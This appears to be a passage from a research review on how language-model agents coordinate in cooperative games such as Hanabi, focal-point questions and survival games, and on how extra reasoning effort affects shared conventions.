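Unlike Cat and Dog, the reduced Hanabi game from earlier has a right code, which a model can find by reading the payoffs carefully. Alice chooses A, B or C to signal her card, and only one code earns the team 10 points every time. Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs for the game. GPT-5.2 worked out that Alice has to choose C with her first card and A with her second. Claude Opus 4.5 settled on A for the first card and B for the second, which it called natural, and calculated that this code would earn 9 points on average.

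Programs from different models averaged 6.5 points together, less than the 8 they could have earned by always choosing B. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that two opposite codes were equally good. The average rose to 9.5 because most programs now matched letters to numbers in order, with A for the first card and C for the second.

In the original game, a model that stops at a natural-looking code has reasoned too little, because the payoffs make a different code better. In the changed game, the models agreed because they shared a habit, and more reasoning could only have given them reasons to abandon it. So whether more deliberation helps depends partly on whether it leads both partners to the same answer.

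### Finding a focal point

Sometimes no action is safe and no answer is best, so the players can only look for an option that stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had already asked around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had three versions, in which players picked an option for themselves, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same option as a partner.

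The researchers measured agreement with a normalised coordination index:

index = *m* · Σ *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of players and *nⱼ* is the number who chose option *j*. The sum divided by *n*(*n* − 1) is the probability that two randomly selected players made the same choice. With five options, random choices give an index of about 1 and complete agreement gives 5. If 30 of 50 players choose one option and the rest split evenly among the other four, the index is 1.94.

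Thinking about a partner helped people much more than it helped the models. In one question, the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing.

| Version | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | 1.46 | 2.80 |
| Guess the partner's choice | 3.58 | 1.89 |
| Choose the same as the partner | 4.33 | 2.71 |

People's tastes differed when they picked for themselves, but they overwhelmingly chose money when they had to match someone. The models agreed most when the prompt didn't mention a partner. These results come from a single question, chosen because the models did badly on it. Across the Amsterdam questions, the models remained competitive with people in all three versions.

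Aharon and colleagues ran two sizes of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort did not reliably raise agreement and sometimes lowered it. In the logs, the larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so a partner might well see a different option first.

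The test may even overstate how well choosing the first option works. Each model answered every question 30 times in each of three orders, so many pairs of answers came from identical lists, where this habit produces agreement. Partners who each saw a freshly shuffled list of five and chose the first option would agree only a fifth of the time.

#### Two examples of overthinking

Aharon and colleagues illustrate overthinking with a question that lists the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. At high effort, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. From a list of colours, it chose red because that is the club's colour.

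These examples are weaker than they appear because both come from a prompt that told the model to choose as a person from Nottingham would, which made the football associations a reasonable response. Across all the questions, the same kind of prompt raised agreement among the models to the human level or above it. A better example may be that the models often chose 1979 without that prompt, because it is the only prime number on the list. Two models that both look for primes will agree, but few people would think to look for them.

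#### Dividing discs with a human partner

A second game from the same paper adds a conflict of interest. Several discs with different values lie on a board, and each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it. The researchers combined GPT-oss's choices with recorded choices of university students.

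Under the standard prompt, the two players together averaged 53.1 points when the model used low reasoning effort, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. Model size mattered much more, with a total of 47.3 for the smaller version and 60.6 for the larger one. The students' choices were already fixed, so only the model's deliberation varied, which is true of few of the other experiments. But the students had never played with the model, so they had no convention with it for extra reasoning to break.

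### Reasoning to different depths

Partners can also differ in how many steps they reason about each other, which is not the same as how long they reason. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define these steps as levels in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. A level-0 agent responds to the situation without predicting its partner's next move. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1.

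In one of their games, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice and remember only their partner's last choice. A level-0 agent sees that their choices match and switches. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it keeps its choice. A level-2 agent expects its partner to keep its choice, so it switches.

| Levels | After a clash | Points out of 75 |
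|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both switch | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | Both switch | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | Both switch | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Both stay | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | One switches | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | One switches | 75 |

Partners one level apart therefore coordinate perfectly, while partners at the same level or two levels apart never do. The paper calls levels one apart "aligned" and all other combinations "misaligned", so its warning about misaligned levels does not mean partners should reason to equal depth.

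When one partner reasons a level deeper, the pair's score can rise or fall. Two agents at level 0 score 0 points, and they score 75 if one of them moves up to level 1. If the other agent then moves up to level 1 as well, the score falls back to 0. This drop is the closest parallel among these studies to the Hanabi agent that deliberates further than its partner expects.

The pattern also appeared in tasks with more room for error. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, partners one level apart needed an average of 44 to 51 steps to deliver a soup, while other pairs needed 84 to 100 and often reached the 100-step limit. The effect shrank when Mu and colleagues gave the agents three choices in the matching game and made their answers more random, and some aligned pairs then scored lower than some misaligned ones. With three choices, two of the three moves avoid a clash, so a wrong prediction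 is less likely to matter.

An agent can also learn its partner's level from experience. One such agent tracks which level has best predicted the partner's past moves, and it scored at least 70 of the 75 points with every fixed partner. But two copies that always trusted the best predictor so far scored 0 when they played together, probably because they kept making the same adjustments. Copies that sometimes tried other predictors averaged 68 or 64 points, depending on how much they remembered.

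All these agents used Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers set the levels by how they arranged the model's prompts. The experiment shows how depth can affect a pair of agents, but it does not show whether longer reasoning changes depth. With a higher reasoning effort, a model might consider more levels, but it might also spend the extra time checking the rules or repeating itself.

### Reasoning that erodes agreement

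Players may agree easily when they answer at once but stop agreeing when they weigh their options. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds with copies of themselves in several simple games. The models either named an action directly or reasoned step by step first.

In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In the Stag Hunt, both do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. The researchers measured the distance between how often each player chose each action and the nearest equilibrium of the game. A distance of 0 means the frequencies match an equilibrium. If one player follows the equilibrium exactly and the other deviates from it in 10% of rounds, the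 distance is 0.14.

| Model | Battle of the Sexes: direct | Battle of the Sexes: reasoning | Stag Hunt: direct | Stag Hunt: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Reasoning increased the distance from equilibrium in seven of eight cases, most for the smallest model. The exception is Qwen2.5-32B, which came much closer to an equilibrium in the Battle of the Sexes. Some of the smaller changes are within the variation between repeated runs.

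Without reasoning, pairs in the Battle of the Sexes mostly chose the opera in every round, although the second player's instructions showed that football had a higher payoff for it. With reasoning, the second player began to push for football, and the two agreed less often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that the opera was the first option on the list. The players may therefore have agreed because both preferred first options, a shared preference that worked as a convention even though neither had any reason for it.

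This is good evidence that reasoning can displace a habit that happens to coordinate two copies of a model. However, the pairs that reasoned did so from the first round, so they never had a working pattern to break. The models are also older and reasoned only because they were prompted to, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

### Failed coordination and deliberate withholding

The same experiments included the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reasoning had a large but different effect. Both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered directly. After reasoning step by step, Llama-3-70B almost always defected, and the two Qwen models also moved most of the way toward defection on average.

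Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also lower a team score, but the players haven't misread each other. Each defects because it scores higher that way whatever its partner does. One way to tell this from a misreading is to ask whether the players would do better if they knew each other's plans. In Cat and Dog they would, because Bob could then read the light correctly or learn that it meant nothing. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who knows its partner will defect still does best by defecting.

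The Battle of the Sexes falls between these cases, since pushing for football serves the second player's own interest, but both players lose points when they choose different events. Games with a single shared reward, such as Hanabi and Cat and Dog, avoid the ambiguity because neither player gains by withholding cooperation.

The prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma also included the hint that mutual defection is the equilibrium, so a model that reasoned at length may simply have followed it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing the hint made little difference, but they tested this only when models answered directly.

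### Language models in Hanabi

In most of these experiments, the players have to find a shared choice, often in a single attempt. None establishes a convention between two partners and then has one of them reason longer. The experiments therefore mainly show how models imagine conventions, while search in Hanabi showed how a player can break one that both partners rely on. The experiments also usually raise effort for both players at once, so they can't show what happens when only one deliberates more.

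Hanabi comes closer to the second problem, because human players have published conventions that language models may have learned. Hayler and colleagues had models play a small version with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and a single life, where the maximum score is 9. The models scored far below the 7.7 points that agents trained by reinforcement learning had reached. Most of their failures occurred because they assumed different conventions were in use.

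In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. It had also just drawn the red 1, which was playable. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at all of GPT-5.2's 1s, expecting it to realise that the hint gave new information only about the new card. But GPT-5.2 reasoned that a partner would not hint at a card that could no longer be played, so it took both cards to be playable. It played the older one and lost the game with a score of zero.

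GPT-5.2 was applying a convention that experienced players call the Good Touch Principle, while Gemini 3 Pro was relying on a different but equally sensible reading of the same hint. If GPT-5.2 had used only the literal content of the hints, it would have treated either 1 as possibly useless. More reasoning could have helped if GPT-5.2 had considered why Gemini repeated the hint, or if Gemini had considered which card a reader of both hints would play.

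In full Hanabi, the evidence suggests that stronger reasoners coordinate better. Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models and found that scores rose with the models' strength. Hayler and colleagues note that the best agents averaged around 15 points, but that these agents relied on deductions supplied by a program and kept their points after losing all three lives. Experienced people score above 20, and the best methods for zero-shot coordination score above 24.

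Playing Hanabi well takes several skills that have little to do with understanding a partner, such as counting the remaining cards and planning when to discard. Reasoning before each move can help a model with all of these and raise the team's score, even if the model still misreads some hints. Stronger models also differ from weaker ones in many ways besides how long they reason, so we can't tell from these scores how the same model would play with more or less reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did better with written conventions, which suggests that part of its difficulty was not knowing what its partner's hints meant.

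### Long tasks with communication

The best evidence that reasoning can help a team comes from a game in which the agents can talk. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which agents explore, trade, build tools and fight. Some tasks require two or more agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job that another must finish within a short time. Each agent can send messages to its teammates and keep private notes.

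The researchers measured progress on these joint tasks separately from progress on the rest of the game. They also tested how much the agents' tools contributed to coordination, and communication made the largest difference. Memory and reasoning also helped when the agents used them to maintain multi-step plans.

This fits with the failures in Cat and Dog. In ALEM, an agent can announce that it is about to start a job, so its partner doesn't have to infer this from an ambiguous signal. The game's instructions also explain which tasks need a partner. On the hardest setting, Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward when given only the rules of the underlying survival game, and 8.8% when given the coordination rules and cues about specific targets. When agents share such information, they can use it in their reasoning and rely less on guesses about what a partner means.

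Still, high reasoning effort did not guarantee good coordination. Tessera and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. On the hardest setting, Gemini earned 17.5% of the coordination reward, about as much as agents that had trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 earned only 4.2%, although it did almost as well as Gemini in the rest of the game, where it earned 11.8% of the reward compared with Gemini's 13.8%. GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more than any other model but seldom revived them.

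Mixed teams also coordinated worse than teams made up of a single model, earning less of the coordination reward despite making more progress on the basic tasks. The cause isn't clear, but copies of one model may be better at predicting each other's messages and plans.

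## What follows for reasoning models deployed among other agents?

Raising an agent's reasoning budget, which a developer may see as an upgrade to that agent alone, also changes the policy its partners face. The agent acts differently in the same situations, while its partners still interpret its actions by how it used to behave. The change can be large. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to usually removing it when its effort rose. This change can't mislead Bob, because he sees the animal once the wall is gone, but a change in what the light means could mislead him.

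More effort also changes how an agent behaves, not just how many mistakes it makes. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), effort levels don't form an ordered scale, and agents without reasoning tend to compensate by taking more steps. When results can be checked reliably, the paper suggests starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failure. On mathematics, science and coding tasks, this did at least as well as constant top effort for every model tested.

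No partner has to interpret the agent in those tasks. In a team, the same rule would act as a private trigger, because Bob wouldn't know which effort setting produced Alice's move. Alice may also never notice that Bob misread her, so she might not know there was a failure to respond to.

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one member of a team of language models changes. The agents take turns adding messages to a shared text, so a change in one agent's messages changes what all the others read. The paper studies fine-tuning, but its bound applies to any change in how an agent chooses its messages. It guarantees that the team will gain at least the amount estimated from the current team's conversations, minus a penalty and an allowance for estimation error. The penalty grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies.

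The guarantee covers only tiny changes. If rewards lose 10% of their weight with each step into the future, the divergence must be below about 0.006 even in the best case. For Claude Opus 5's choice in Cat and Dog, the divergence between low and high effort is at least 1.3. Xie and colleagues also warn that replacing an agent can lower the team's score, since their guarantee applies only to updates made after the replacement.

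The analysis also supports testing a changed agent with live partners. If developers update ten agents in turn but evaluate them all on conversations recorded before the first update, the penalty is 5.5 times as large as it would be if they recorded new conversations after each update.

### Which rules have language models been tested on?

Most of the safeguards from the earlier sections come from Hanabi, and their use with language models is still an extrapolation.

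| Possible rule | Evidence from search programs or trained agents | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Let only one agent deliberate more | Yes, in Hanabi | Only with recorded human choices |
| Leave the usual action only for a clear gain | Yes, in Hanabi | None |
| Decide when to deliberate from information everyone has | Yes, in Hanabi | None |
| Stay close to a known convention | Yes, in Hanabi | Some, with written conventions |
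| Avoid signals with arbitrary meanings | Yes, in Hanabi | Yes, in small games |
| Try to move the partner to a better convention | Yes, in three simulated tasks | None |
| Announce choices or plans | Yes, with repair robots | Yes, in a survival game |

A developer could imitate the deviation threshold by treating the low-effort answer as the usual action and accepting the high-effort answer only if the expected gain is clear. This approach is untested and would require a way to estimate the gain.

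### A test of one agent's extra reasoning

An experiment on broken conventions has to start with a pair that has a working one. It could proceed as follows:

1. Give both agents a written convention, or let them form one over several rounds, and check that they follow it at low effort.
2. Raise Alice's effort while Bob's model, prompt and effort stay fixed. Then return Alice to low effort and raise only Bob's.
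3. Raise both.
4. Use the same starting positions throughout, and run the low-effort condition twice to see how much scores differ by chance.

In the earlier hint example, the team's score rose when either player searched alone but fell below the blueprint's average when both did. If language models showed the same pattern, each could pass a test with a fixed partner, yet the pair could fail once both were upgraded. If the score fell when only Alice's effort rose, she would probably be misjudging how Bob interprets her.

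The average score is not enough, because it doesn't show how often a pair fails badly. A pair that always earns 8 points has the same average as one that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest. Hayler and colleagues therefore also count severe failures, which in Cat and Dog are games that end with 0 points or fewer. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points with a copy of itself, close to the safe 5, but 9% of its games were severe failures.

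Researchers could take positions from the low-effort games and ask Alice for her move many times at each effort setting. This would measure how often she departs from the convention, separately from how often Bob misreads her when she does.

Bob may also understand a change and still fail to act on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that language-model agents often continue with an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly changed course. They measure how often an agent judges its partner's behaviour correctly but chooses an action that doesn't fit it.

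Such a test needs many games. At high effort, GPT-5 mini's scores in Cat and Dog had a standard deviation of about 9 points. With 100 games per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and reducing this to 0.5 takes about 650 games per setting. Using the same starting positions in both settings should reduce the number of games needed if some positions are harder than others. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) illustrates the danger of small samples. It compared two ways for agents to share information with a baseline of no sharing and found no detectable effect, but only 8 to 17 pairs of runs were informative in the cases where coordination mattered.

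### Shared instructions against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues tested a simple safeguard, called a coordination-friendly definition, for models that have no agreed policy. It is a short text that independent developers agree on and add to their agents' prompts. It contains general principles and no instructions for a particular game.

Under the handwritten version, an agent should reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It checks whether a different signalling convention would work just as well, and whether two symmetric players could swap the roles it has in mind. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first check because "on means dog" would work equally well, so Alice should remove the wall.

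With this definition in the prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 5 points at low, medium and high effort, compared with −0.75 to 1.20 without it. The definition also worked between different models. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations, with five games each. The average was 3.3 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.3 when the prompt included examples of good coordination in other games. With the definition, every game ended with 5 points.

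Language-model agents that satisfy the definition give up a possible gain to avoid a misunderstanding, as Hanabi agents do when they fall back on the blueprint. They can lose more, though, because they may stop signalling altogether, while a Hanabi blueprint still contains informative signals.

This happened in the ten-round version of the game, where a pair can form a convention as it plays. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 95.8 points to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because both took the safe choice in every round. The benefit was that no games ended below the guaranteed 50 points, compared with 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's without the definition.

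Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the partners will meet. Suppose Bob guesses the meaning of the first signal at random, and both players learn the right meaning from the result. They average 0 points in the first round and earn 10 in each later one, while the safe choice earns 5 every time. Signalling ties with the safe choice over two rounds and beats it over three or more. A developer might therefore apply the definition only to single encounters, or where one misunderstanding would be very harmful.

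The definition can also cause trouble when somebody has to go first. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the definition, Grok's average score rose from −149.7 to −15.9, apparently because it avoided collapses, which carry a 1,000-point penalty. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, because players waited for each other. The players could swap any decision about who goes first, so every such decision fails the second check.

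Hayler and colleagues also used language models to generate and test alternative definitions automatically. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. Under it, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that are good "only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale". Taken literally, this rule would also forbid the finesse in Hanabi and the jump in the trampoline game, which work because the partner infers one unstated reason. In the small version of Hanabi, neither definition raised the scores of models that chose their moves one at a time.

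### Do copies of one model coordinate better?

Copies of a model coordinate well when they have to make the same choice, but much less well when they have to make different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

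| Task | People | Copies of one model | Pairs including different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The copies agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to, so much of their success at matching comes from habits they already share. Deliberation may weaken these habits. When the researchers told models to think thoroughly about the first task, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Most models wrote only slightly more reasoning, so the result doesn't show what a large increase in effort would do.

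Telling the models that they faced an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and lowered it by only 2.0 when they had to differ. In Cat and Dog, the same information made GPT-5.2 much less likely to remove the wall. Developers therefore can't count on a model to make good use of knowing that its partner is a copy.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar weakness in single-round games without communication. They told each of 13 models that its partners ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and 0 meant the pair did only as well as the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller open-weight models did fairly well when both players gained by matching, but scored below −0.5 when the players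 had to choose different actions.

Larger groups did worse. The researchers tested only the open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents, because the others were too expensive to run. Some models beat the equilibrium benchmark in several types of game when there were two possible actions, but nearly all fell below it in most types when there were three actions.

A developer can prevent many of these clashes by giving each copy a number or a role. Random choice also helps. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models simply tried to differ.

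Copies may also stop behaving alike if they run at different effort settings, as Claude Opus 5's choices in Cat and Dog suggest.

### When to press for a better convention

An agent that always adapts to its partner may get stuck with a poor convention even when the partner could have learned a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find out whether a partner can change. Some training partners followed a single convention, while others could adapt to several conventions but not all. The resulting agent tries a more valuable convention first and adapts to its partner if the partner doesn't follow.

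The table compares ConventionPlay with the best other method for each task and kind of partner, when every convention has a different value. Scores are normalised, and the ConventionPlay figures are for the stronger of its two versions.

| Task | Fixed partners: best other method | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
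| Choosing matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing manufacturing work | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarize their results as gains of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0% to 5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger in the manufacturing task with only some conventions better than others, where ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best other method scored 81.3. When all conventions were equally good, there was little to gain from pressing for a different one.

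If pressing gains 10% with an adaptive partner and loses 5% with a fixed one, it improves the average result when more than a third of partners can adapt. If the gain is 50% instead, the threshold falls to one in eleven.

These figures depend on mistakes doing little harm and on agents interacting repeatedly. In the 20-round matching task, ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six rounds before giving way to a fixed partner, while most other methods settled within three. Each failed attempt lost only that round's reward. In Hanabi, a similar attempt could lose a life, and in a single encounter the agent would have no later rounds in which to benefit.

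The method is also untested with language models. Models that keep to an outdated plan, as Goel and colleagues describe, might look like fixed partners even if they could eventually adapt. An agent would then need to persist with its proposal for longer or state it to its partner.

### Signals during the task

Language models coordinate much better when they can communicate. When Tessera and colleagues removed messages from ALEM, their survival game, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of the coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma-4-31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Removing reasoning also lowered both models' coordination, so reasoning and communication seem to complement each other. When Gemini made a plan in its reasoning, it also recorded one in its notes or messages 88.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Gemma.

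Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for building such signals into teams trained by reinforcement learning. They propose a coordinator that observes the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a role or a goal, while the agents choose their own actions in between. Their main concern is that conditions may change after training in ways that no single agent can see, leaving even well-trained agents with no way to realign.

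In the simplest example, identical agents choose among as many lanes as there are agents. An agent earns the team 1 point if it is alone in its lane and, in one version, loses the team 1 point if it shares. In that version, a team of four averages −0.6 points if the agents choose at random and earns 4 if a coordinator assigns each agent its own lane.

Fixed numbers would solve this problem just as well, but they fail when the right assignment depends on something the agents can't observe. In a 200-step simulation, the right assignment changed every 25 steps. A coordinator that sent signals at least that often could respond to every change, while a slower one missed some and left agents in the wrong lanes. A team therefore needs more frequent signals when its conditions change faster.

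The example makes signals necessary by design, so it doesn't show how often real teams need them. Lee and colleagues also limit their argument to teams under a single operator, such as warehouse robots, and exclude independently built agents such as self-driving cars from different companies. They mention language models only briefly, noting that many systems already have one agent that assigns subtasks to the others.

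A coordinator adds computation and delay, and it can fail. In the simulation, agents that lost their coordinator continued with the last signal they had received. In one setting, the team then scored 432 instead of 670, and teams that had relied on less frequent signals lost less. A compromised coordinator is a more serious risk because it could misdirect every agent at once. Lee and colleagues assume that the coordinator is trustworthy and offer no protection against this.
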